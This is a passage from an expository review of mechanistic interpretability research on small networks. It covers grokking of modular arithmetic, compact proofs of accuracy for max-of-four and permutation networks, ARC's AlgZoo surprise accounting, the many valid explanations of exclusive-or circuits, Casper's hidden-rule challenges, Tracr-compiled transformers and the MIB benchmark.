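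The derivation requires an activation function that is curved at zero. Tanh is not, and tanh networks generalised poorly in the tests in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, yet Swaroop's tanh networks learned to add almost perfectly. Biases could explain the difference. That paper's networks have none, but a bias would move a tanh neuron to a curved part of its response. On one side of zero the curve bends downwards, which would reverse the sign of C and leave the output phase half a turn away from the sum of the input phases. Swaroop observed such half-turns, but nobody has tested this explanation.

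The method also applies to other tables, such as the bitwise exclusive-or of two numbers from 0 to 63. In that case, the patterns that keep their form are made of +1s and −1s and are called the Hadamard basis, and trained neurons did develop them. Morwani and colleagues' theorem for groups already covers this case, since exclusive-or forms a group that meets the theorem's conditions, but it describes the best network, not how training proceeds.

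### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, got the same sudden generalisation from a method with no neurons and no gradient descent. They used a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training input. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Fit the kernel machine exactly to the training pairs.
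2. Measure which directions in the input change its outputs most, averaged over the training pairs.
3. Rescale the inputs so that those directions count for more in the similarity.

For arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero in every round. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then rose quickly to 100 percent. During the flat period, the grid of numbers from step 2 was already becoming more regular. In the final grid, the entry for each pair of values of a and b depended only on their sum or only on their difference, with wraparound. For multiplication, the same pattern appeared after reordering the values by discrete logarithm.

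When Mallinar and colleagues rescaled the inputs with a random grid of this kind, the regularity alone was enough for an ordinary kernel machine to learn addition without any repetition. Rescaling also helped neural networks trained on 17.5 percent of the table. They reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with ordinary inputs had not done so after 3,000.

Neurons, gradient descent or weight decay therefore can't fully explain why learners pick up the structure of this table. The table's symmetry is common to both methods. But the result doesn't refute the lottery as an account of what happens inside a network. Kernel machines also don't explain why each neuron has one frequency or why a transformer uses only five, since a random grid of this kind generally contains all frequencies.

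The proof accompanying these experiments shows that a kernel machine computes exactly the Fourier method when it has the full table and a separate, specially chosen grid for each answer. The experiments used only part of the table and one learned grid for all answers, and for that case Mallinar and colleagues offer a conjecture.

### Where the assumptions fail

Holding out test cells breaks the exact cancellations. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 percent of the table, each row had about 34 of its 113 cells. A wave of height 1 averages to zero over the full row, but over 34 random cells its average is typically about 0.1 away from zero. Different frequencies then affect each other, and the uniform average in the proof of Morwani and colleagues is no longer justified. In an experiment by He and colleagues, who also trained on 75 percent of their table, the network memorized the training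 set and got about 70 percent of the test pairs right. The pairs it got right were those whose mirror image was in the training set. Its neurons had a main frequency mixed with others, which weight decay later removed, though the researchers only observed this and did not prove it.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* bounds the error from missing cells and wrong labels, and the bound shrinks as p grows. However, for activation functions like GELU, which have a linear part, the error can shrink more slowly than the main effect as the starting weights get smaller. The bound is therefore weakest for small starting weights, which the theory requires. In practice, the simplified training steps still pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

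A standard transformer departs from the theory in other ways. Attention can multiply waves before they reach the neurons. The neurons also share a learned embedding, so a change to the embedding that helps one neuron alters the input of all the others, and the neurons don't develop independently even at the start of training. None of these theorems explains why networks with learned embeddings settle on a handful of frequencies.

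Without symmetry, there may be no set of patterns that splits training into separate problems. There are p to the power p² ways to fill a p × p table with answers, about 3 × 10¹⁷ for p = 5, and hardly any of them follow a rule that would let a network work out the missing cells. Networks can fail even when the rule is a short formula. Gromov's networks and those of Power and colleagues failed on the same cubic rule, and Gromov left open how to predict which rules a network can learn.

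## Proofs and how much an explanation saves over checking every input

We can prove the accuracy of a network that adds modulo 113 by running it on all 12,769 input pairs and counting the right answers, without understanding how it works. To add anything to that proof, an explanation of how the network adds should save work by letting us establish its accuracy without running every pair.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement. A brute-force proof runs the network on every input. A compact proof takes less computation, but the minimum accuracy it guarantees is usually lower than the true accuracy. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by how little computation a proof based on it needs and how high an accuracy that proof guarantees. Proving that a network gets at least 0 percent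 of its inputs right takes no computation, so a proof that takes little computation is useful only if its guarantee is well above zero.

Each compact proof combines a calculation on a particular network's weights with a general argument that the result can't exceed the network's true accuracy. The argument holds for every network of the same design, so a mistaken explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't make the guarantee false.

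A proof is a stricter test of an explanation than variance explained. The formula for Nanda and colleagues' network could leave out 5 percent of the variance in the logits without harm, but a proof has to assume the worst possible effect of the part left out. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. They replace the unexplained part with the most damaging values it could take, whereas an ordinary ablation would use zeros or averages.

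### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list. In the main experiment, each list had four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. They chose four because a brute-force proof was not feasible for longer lists. Each transformer had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 transformers with different seeds, each on 384,000 random lists, and the average accuracy over all possible lists was 99.92 percent.

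All 151 networks work in a similar way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. In the list 12, 40, 43, 7, the number 43 therefore gets about 40 times as much attention as the number 40. The head then copies what it attends to into the logits. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

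To use this in a proof, Gross and colleagues split the network into three paths. One determines how much attention each number gets, and another determines what each number adds to the logits if the head attends to it. The third, the direct path, carries the last number in the list to the logits without going through the head. A number's position in the list has little effect on any of these paths.

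The cubic proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Whether the right answer beats a given wrong answer depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each position in the list. Suppose the largest number is 43 and the last is 7. Each of the other two positions adds a term, and the sum is lowest when both hold the number with the lower term. So if the network is right on 12, 12, 43, 7 and on 40, 40, 43, 7, it must also be right on 12, 40, 43, 7. The proof accounts for the small effects of position by assuming the worst order.

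Only lists with at most three different numbers need checking, so the number of cases grows roughly with the cube of 64. To get below that, the shorter proofs treat the paths separately and assume the worst about each. Some also replace the tables for attention and the direct path with simpler approximations, plus a limit on the error. These are the averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
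|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Paths treated separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Attention and direct path also approximated | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 2²² | 0.0003% |
| Cheapest treatment of attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof loses less than 5 percentage points and, on these figures, needs about 4 million times fewer operations. The brute-force estimate looks too high, because it implies about 8 million operations per list for a network with 8,300 weights. Even at a more plausible 65,000 per list, the cubic proof would still need about 30,000 times fewer operations.

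A formally valid proof can be practically useless. The guarantee of 0.0003 percent, for example, covers about 57 of the 16.8 million lists, fewer than the 64 lists in which all four numbers are equal.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the shorter kind. Some variants show that knowledge about the network can raise a guarantee without extra computation. Suppose one path adds y to a score, another subtracts y, and y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always zero, but adding the lowest value of each path gives 0 − 10 = −10. A researcher who knows that both paths vary mainly with y can move the shared part from one path to the other before finding the lowest values. Without this step, the guarantee of 70.2 percent in the table drops to 34.9 percent.

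Gross and colleagues could not bound the copying step's errors without multiplying out the full table for that step. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. Because of this multiplication, the last few proofs listed in the table require about the same amount of computation, even though they handle the other paths with less.

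Guarantees from proofs of different lengths are hard to compare. Within one type of short proof, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely. But across types, proofs that used more of the explanation gave lower guarantees, because they were also shorter and left out more detail. A very short proof with a low guarantee can therefore reflect a better understanding than a long proof with a high one.

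The saving matters most when there are too many inputs to run. For lists of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4 percent on average. Sampling put the networks' average accuracy at 99.5 percent, and for a network this accurate, 10,000 random lists would be enough, for practical purposes, to rule out an accuracy below 99 percent. The proof gives a much worse estimate of accuracy than sampling does, but it carries no risk of error from an unrepresentative sample.

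### Why small errors add up

The attention scores in these networks fit in a 64 × 64 table, with one row for each possible last number and one column for each number the head might attend to. The table is very simple because one pattern, in which the score rises with the size of the attended number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The network doesn't store this table, which is the product of four weight matrices. The proofs that need the least computation avoid multiplying these matrices out.

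These proofs keep the main pattern in each grid and limit the size of what is left over. The leftovers are small and look like noise, so they probably mostly cancel, but the proof must also hold if they don't. Each multiplication adds up 32 products. If 32 errors of equal size have unrelated signs, their sum is typically about 5.7 times a single error (the square root of 32). In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the sum is 32 times a single error. Over three multiplications, the worst case is about 180 times the typical case.

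When Gross and colleagues approximated every grid in this way, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. In that case, a researcher could understand every part of the network's computation that serves its task and still be unable to prove much about the network.

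The problem is worse in deeper networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in several layers with one shared set of features. At each layer, the limit on the incoming error is multiplied by the most that layer could stretch any difference between two inputs. If each of ten layers could at most double a difference, the limit would grow about a thousandfold, even if the real errors never grew.

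### Rival explanations of the same networks

Researchers can also use proofs to compare competing explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* for networks that combine permutations of five objects. Researchers disagree about whether the neurons in these networks multiply matrices or detect cosets.

Their own explanation draws on both. The 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation act on a four-dimensional space, where they rearrange five evenly spaced points, one for each object, just as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron onto itself rearranges its corners. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron using this representation corresponds to a pair of these points, and that its input weights for either permutation take only about five different values. These values come from the matrices, but each is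 shared by 24 permutations that form a coset, so both earlier groups had described something real.

The missing part was how the neurons work together. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of points, and all of these neurons measure the points along the same direction. A candidate answer's score then depends only on how it differs from the right answer. In such a network, the right answer leads by the same amount on all 14,400 input pairs, so checking one pair is enough.

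Real networks only approximate this. The proof therefore builds an idealised version from the network's weights and calculates how far the real logits could be from the ideal ones on each pair. If that distance is smaller than the right answer's lead, the pair counts as correct.

Wu and colleagues applied this proof to 100 trained networks. It guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 percent and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The guarantee averaged 91.7 percent for the 55 networks whose weights fitted the explanation and was zero for the other 45. Some of those 45 lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, while in others the direction varied from pair to pair. Without the failed proofs, the researchers would not have discovered that they didn't understand these networks.

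A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0 percent for every network. That explanation requires a neuron's two inputs to cancel when the product falls in a certain coset. Many sets of weights meet this requirement, and the proof has to allow for all of them, including some that would add badly chosen scores elsewhere. The matrix explanation doesn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from it either.

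A guarantee of zero doesn't refute an explanation, because the guarantee also depends on how researchers translate the informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly harsh assumptions about the cosets. Ablations, on the other hand, can seem to support a false explanation. The researchers repeated the ablations that had seemed to support the coset explanation, this time on a network for which it could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. A high guarantee is therefore much stronger support for an explanation than a successful ablation, while a low guarantee is only weak evidence against one.

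The new explanation also accounts for a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks often learned representations with larger matrices before simpler ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of points that trade places. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and needs 5 points, so it requires at least 25 neurons. Another representation uses matrices of the same size but needs 10 points and at least 100 neurons, and networks learn it much less often.

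### Circuits with guarantees

In the work on groups and on lists, an explanation reduces the computation needed for a proof. Researchers can also use proofs to find the explanation, though this takes more computation.

A common way to find a circuit is to remove components one at a time as long as the output stays close to the original on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample with a verifier, a program that can prove that no input in a given range breaks a rule. They gave the full network and the candidate circuit the same input and had the verifier check that their outputs never differed by more than a set amount anywhere in the range.

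They tested this on small image networks. Pixel values are continuous, so even the images very close to a given one are too many to list. For each task they searched for 100 circuits with each method, then checked whether the circuits still matched the network on all images in a small neighbourhood of the originals:

| Task | Sampled circuits that passed | Time with sampling | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
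| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the circuits found with the verifier passed, because the search only accepts circuits that pass. They were slightly larger than those found by sampling, with about 16 neurons instead of 13 on handwritten digits. The proofs took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as sampling, and they don't cover images outside the chosen neighbourhoods.

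Hadad and colleagues also addressed what to put in place of the removed components, by letting them take any values they could reach on nearby images. Of the circuits found by setting the removed components to zero, 38 to 58 percent still matched the network, depending on the task. Of those found by using averages instead of zeros, 33 to 63 percent did.

Even a circuit that matches the model perfectly may contain components it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and so only four possible inputs. Suppose a circuit takes the exclusive-or of three components, which hold x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing any one component changes the output, so all three look necessary, but removing both copies of x₁ at once changes nothing. They prove that removing components one at a time avoids this problem under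 certain conditions, one of which is that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies local guarantees to pretrained transformers. Researchers had often identified mechanisms in these models, such as particular attention heads, from single inputs. The method checks whether such a mechanism persists throughout a bounded neighbourhood of the input.

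### Counting surprise in bits

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might avoid the build-up of errors by considering typical behaviour instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, takes this approach in *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of tiny networks for other researchers to explain. ARC asks them for a mechanistic estimate, which derives a network's accuracy from its weights instead of from trying out examples. The estimate comes with no guarantee, so researchers don't have to assume that every unexplained error has the worst possible effect.

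One of ARC's two standards for such an estimate is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how improbable something is. A coin landing heads has one bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row have ten. To someone who knows nothing about a network that adds modulo 113, each right answer has a 1 in 113 chance, which gives it about 6.8 bits of surprise. The full table of 12,769 right answers has about 87,000 bits, and a good explanation should reduce that total.

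However, an explanation's total is the surprise that remains once it is known, plus the surprise of whatever the researcher had to find in the weights to support it. If an explanation made every right answer 99 percent likely, only about 185 of the 87,000 bits would remain. But if it relied on two weights being equal to within one part in 1,024, that coincidence would add 10 bits. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues has roughly 225,000 weights, so an explanation that needed just one bit from each of them would add more bits than the table contains.

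This rules out some easy answers. Saying that the network adds correctly because it has learned addition isn't enough, since no one has yet shown that anything in the weights makes that likely. A list of all the weights isn't an explanation either, even though the weights determine every output.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise, in bits, is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. Its other, more practical standard is that the estimate should be at least as close to the true accuracy as an estimate from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

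### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

AlgZoo contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on four kinds of task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The numbers are real-valued and drawn from a normal distribution, so the task is not exhaustive, and an explanation has to beat sampling rather than checking every input.

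These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each one. The smallest has two hidden neurons and 10 weights. Its lists have only two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It gets about one list in 13,000 wrong.

ARC designed by hand a network of this size that never makes a mistake. After it has read x₀ and x₁, one neuron holds x₁ − x₀ if that is positive, and the other holds x₀ − x₁ if that is positive, so whichever neuron is on shows which number is smaller. The trained network does almost the same thing. The difference between its two logits follows one of six simple formulas, depending on the signs and relative sizes of the inputs. Four of the formulas always have the right sign. In the other two, the weights on x₀ and x₁ should be equal in size but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network can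 be wrong when the numbers are nearly equal.

From this mismatch alone, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to match that precision. The total surprise was about 40 bits, including 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly had to select the weights about this strongly, and counts the network as fully understood.

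The next network has four hidden neurons and 32 weights. It takes lists of three numbers and is right 98.5 percent of the time. An explanation that checked every formula separately would already be too long to count as a good one, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several cases at once. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC describes the network as more or less fully understood, though with less confidence than for the smallest one. ARC also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

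The largest of the three models has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, takes lists of ten numbers, and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC could understand only five of its neurons. One tracks the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds that maximum, if it does. The other three compare the latest number with the maximum of the list so far, though two of them leave out one of the earlier numbers.

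The maximum of a list with one number left out is useful for this task. If the number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest number. Otherwise, the maximum doesn't change. ARC used this idea to build a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99 percent of the time, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. The trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the approximations used for the first five introduce errors that ARC has not dealt with. ARC can no longer go through the formulas one by one either, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list.

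The 432-weight network is about 500 times smaller than the modular-addition transformer, but it has been harder to explain by this standard than its size suggests. The proofs for permutations and for the largest number worked because one calculation could cover many inputs. ARC has found no comparable shortcut for this network.

Its open challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy from the weights as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. So that a method can't succeed by luck, ARC proposes adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks. Sampling is hard to match even here, since ten thousand random lists take about 30 million multiplications and give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard matching sampling as "a major research breakthrough".

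## Tests of interpretability methods where the answer can be checked

Wu and colleagues found that ablations seemed to support the coset explanation even on a network for which they knew it could not be true. Researchers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can't tell when a method gives a wrong one. Small tasks make it possible to check. Researchers can list every possible explanation of a tiny network and count how many pass the usual tests, train a network on a secret rule and ask someone else to find it, or build a network that runs an algorithm of their choice.

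### Every explanation of an exclusive-or network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed explanations of networks that compute the exclusive-or of two bits. Their example networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. There are only four possible combinations of input bits, and the networks are small enough for a computer to try every subset of neurons and connections.

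Méloux and colleagues tried both of the ways researchers usually look for an explanation. One is to find a circuit that gives the right answers without the rest of the network, then work out what each of its neurons does. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values.

Researchers searched for circuits by running each possible subnetwork on its own. In one network, 85 subnetworks computed exclusive-or without an error. The researchers then tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off and counting activations above it as 1. On average, a circuit had 536 interpretations in which all the gates were consistent with one another.

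A neuron from another of their networks shows how one circuit can have several readings:

| Inputs | Activation | Reading with cut-off −0.003 | Reading with cut-off 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | in between | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes "not both" with the lower cut-off and "neither" with the higher one. Either reading can be part of a consistent explanation if the other neurons' gates change to match. Some of this ambiguity comes from allowing only two values per neuron. This neuron has three levels, one for each possible number of ones in the input, and a three-valued reading would cover both gates.

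Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms instead, listing 56 short formulas that compute exclusive-or using AND, OR and NOT. They tested whether a network follows a formula by replacing activations for one input with those for another. For example, the formula (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) gives 1 for the inputs 0 and 1, but it gives 0 if the A AND B step takes the value it would have for 1 and 1. So if a neuron holds A AND B, giving it the activation it has for 1 and 1 should also change the network's output from 1 to 0. A formula passes if the network matches it for every intermediate step and all 16 combinations of original and replacement inputs.

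Four of the 56 formulas passed. The two searches gave these totals for two networks of the same size:

| | One network | Another network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute exclusive-or | 85 | 59 |
| Consistent readings of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas that passed | 2 | 4 |
| Ways to match those formulas to neurons | 159 | 12 |

The four formulas all combine an AND with an OR, and their differences are minor. Two differ only in which level of a neuron counts as 1, and the other two add a step that doesn't change the result. Much of the disagreement about location arises because two neurons in the first hidden layer both encode the OR, so an explanation can name either one.

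Larger networks had far more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000, even though they skipped the largest circuits. The median number of ways to match formulas to neurons grew from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading.

Exclusive-or may have so many explanations partly because it is an easy test. There are only 16 ways to assign an output bit to each of the four inputs, so a subnetwork can easily get all four right by luck. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A subnetwork that adds modulo 113 would have to choose correctly among 113 answers for each of 12,769 input pairs, which is much harder to do by luck.

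They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. But those layers were as small as the exclusive-or networks and had a single output, so it is unclear how many valid circuits there would be in a network with a more demanding task.

These results make it hard to justify the phrase "the circuit", which Méloux and colleagues found in several well-known papers. Even if a subnetwork gives the right answers on its own, many others may too, and this test doesn't show which of them the full network relies on.

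One possible reply is to accept several explanations, provided that each predicts what the network does or helps people control it. Physicists similarly have two formulations of classical mechanics that use different terms but make the same predictions. The comparison holds only if the explanations also make the same predictions, and two circuits that give the same outputs on all four inputs can still differ in what they predict will happen when someone removes a neuron.

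Another reply is to set stricter criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an explanation. Méloux and colleagues think it is more promising to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including those it would otherwise leave out. They also suggest combining several kinds of test, but leave open whether any such criteria could single out one explanation.

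### A hidden rule on a 113 × 113 grid

A researcher who chooses the task usually knows what to look for in the network. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper describes two challenges from 2023 that removed this advantage. For each, he made up a rule, trained a network on it, and published the network but kept the rule secret. He asked others to recover the program that produced the labels and explain how the network worked. He wanted a test that the solvers had not chosen to suit their own methods.

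In one challenge, a one-layer transformer received two numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112, and had to output a label of 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 pairs. The secret program starts with a score of zero and changes it in four steps:

1. Add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Round x√x down to a whole number, take the remainder on division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to the score.
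4. If the score is now below −3 and y is less than 133 − x, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. For x = 50 and y = 20, only the second condition on the squares holds, so the score is −2. Rounding 50√50 down gives 353, which leaves a remainder of 1, so step 3 adds −4. The last step raises the score from −6 to −0.5, so the label is 0.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out the mechanism in about 24 working hours. They ran the network on the full grid, and it got 98.6 percent of the labels right, with about 180 errors.

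Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first fixed the attention at its average over all inputs. The network still got 92.7 percent of the labels right, so they concentrated on this simpler version. With fixed attention, the input to the MLP is the sum of one vector for x and one for y, and only two directions in it matter much. Along each direction, x and y each contribute a number, and a test that they called a filter checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Each filter marks out a shape on the grid. The MLP does little more than combine the two filters with an AND, so the network outputs 1 where the shapes overlap.

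The two filters reproduced 97.9 percent of the simplified network's labels and 91.5 percent of the full network's. To test the explanation on the full network, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced everything that shouldn't matter with values from other inputs, chosen at random:

- They replaced the activity along all but two of the 128 directions.
- Along the remaining two, they replaced each value with another on the same side of the threshold.
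- Where one filter was off, they replaced the other filter's value with any value at all, because the AND should be off either way.

With all these replacements made together, the figure was 94.1 percent. The paper describes this both as the share of labels that matched the unaltered network's and as the share that were correct. The figure in a related test was 99.3 percent, higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that both figures measure agreement with the network.

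The explanation therefore covers most of what the network does, but it misses more labels than the network gets wrong. Like the formula that left out 5 percent of the variance in Nanda and colleagues' network, it is of limited use for predicting rare failures. Casper noticed that the errors were close to curved boundaries between the two labels and wanted to know why, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not explain this.

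They also did not recover the program. They argued that the network had never learned it and had instead stored the shapes on the grid in compressed form. Four lists of about 113 numbers each, two per filter, were enough to reproduce most of the labels, and nothing in the lists suggested square roots or remainders.

No method could recover part of the program. The score is always a whole number before step 4, so adding 5 instead of 5.5 gives the same label on every pair. Even a perfect network trained on the full grid would contain no information about which number the program used.

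Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not count the missing program as a failure. They wanted to understand the network, and they expected that knowing the original program would not help them predict the network's behaviour any better. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He agreed that the result was no general loss for the field, but saw it as a counterexample to the idea that networks contain neat programs like the one Nanda and colleagues found. He argued that if networks mostly fill in labels from nearby training examples, researchers should not expect to find such programs, and understanding a network may teach them little about the subject it was trained on.

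Both conclusions fit the result, because Casper's secret program describes the labels and the solution describes the network. One network trained on one deliberately awkward rule can't show how common neat programs are. Casper's other challenge had the opposite outcome. An image classifier had learned labels based on each image's distance from one particular image. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had developed detectors for that image, and they recovered the rule. However, someone else found the same rule without looking inside the network, using a hint that Casper had published, so recovering a rule is not enough to show that an interpretability method works.

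### Transformers with a planted algorithm

Researchers know a network's algorithm for certain if they build it in themselves. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Operations on a single position become MLP layers, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.

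A program that sorts distinct numbers needs two main steps. It first counts how many numbers in the list are smaller than each one, then moves each number to the position given by its count, with positions numbered from 0. For the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. In the compiled transformer, an attention layer and an MLP do the counting, and a second attention layer does the moving.

The compiler needs the set of values that each variable can take, which it can compute because the program has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length. It then reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each variable. For example, in a program that computes the fraction of symbols so far that are the letter x, one dimension records whether the current symbol is x and another holds the fraction. Researchers can run an interpretability method on the resulting network and check its output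 against the program.

This tidiness also makes compiled transformers unrealistic. *InterpBench* (2024) notes that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they lack superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. A method could therefore do well on a compiled transformer and fail on a trained one. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) raises the same concern.

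To make compiled transformers more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed their residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression and left all other weights unchanged. The compressed networks dropped features that the task didn't need and stored less important ones in superposition. *InterpBench* goes further and provides trained transformers that implement a known circuit but have weights and activations similar to those of ordinary transformers.

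Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, used these networks to test methods that rank connections by importance. A score of 1 means that every connection in the planted circuit ranks above every other connection, and a random order should score about 0.5. They also tested the methods on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, where nobody knows the true circuit. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Here they measured how far the circuits' preference for the right name differed from the full model's, so lower is better:

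| Method | Planted circuits (higher is better) | Mismatch with GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Measured effect of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast estimate of the effect | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Estimate averaged over several inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Estimate averaged over several activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

All four methods found circuits that behaved almost exactly like GPT-2 on this task, but their results on the planted circuits differed widely. The method that measured each connection's effect directly came closest to GPT-2's behaviour, yet it ranked the planted connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples. It also tests one connection at a time, so it can miss the effects of changing several together. The two columns cover different networks, so the comparison is imperfect.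 Still, it fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that a circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour without being the only possible explanation.

### Looking for the carried one

Superposition makes features hard to find because a single neuron may respond to several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network used to separate them. It is trained to reproduce the activations of the network under study after passing them through a layer with many more neurons than there are activations. Training also pushes it to use only a few of these neurons for any one input, in the hope that each neuron will come to represent one feature.

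To check whether this works, researchers need a feature they can define exactly. Mueller and colleagues used the carried one in two-digit addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so 1 carries over to the tens. There is no carry in 30 + 47. If a language model uses the carry method, then replacing its carry for 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32.

They tested this on two language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with 2 and 8 billion weights. For each layer, they chose the features that best matched the carry and swapped them between sums. The table lists the percentage of swaps that gave the predicted answer, averaged over the layers, with the best layer in brackets:

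| Features swapped | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to match the carry | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Single neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Directions of greatest variation | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

The sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons in Gemma and somewhat worse in Llama. They also did worse than neurons on multiple-choice science questions, where the features to find were the right answer and its position in the list of choices. These results are disappointing because sparse autoencoders are meant to improve on neurons. The autoencoders tested were publicly available and had learned their features without supervision. An autoencoder trained on sums might do better.

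The low scores for all methods have more than one possible cause. The carry might be spread over several places or stored in a way that no set of directions captures. The models might also add without computing a carry. On the science questions, trained directions reached 99 percent in Llama's best layer, so the method can work when the features are present. But nobody built a carry into these models, so the test doesn't show whether the methods missed it or the models don't use one.

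Newer methods improved some of the benchmark's scores in an open competition, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Entrants found better circuits by averaging several methods or by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. One team made large gains in finding features by using non-linear transformations of the activations instead of linear directions.

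These gains are hard to interpret. The circuit results don't include the new methods' scores on planted circuits, so they show only that the circuits they find behave more like the full models. If activations contain the two operands but no carry, a flexible enough non-linear transformation could also compute the carry from the operands. A successful swap would then reflect what the transformation can compute more than how the model adds.

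### Readable values that play no part in the answer

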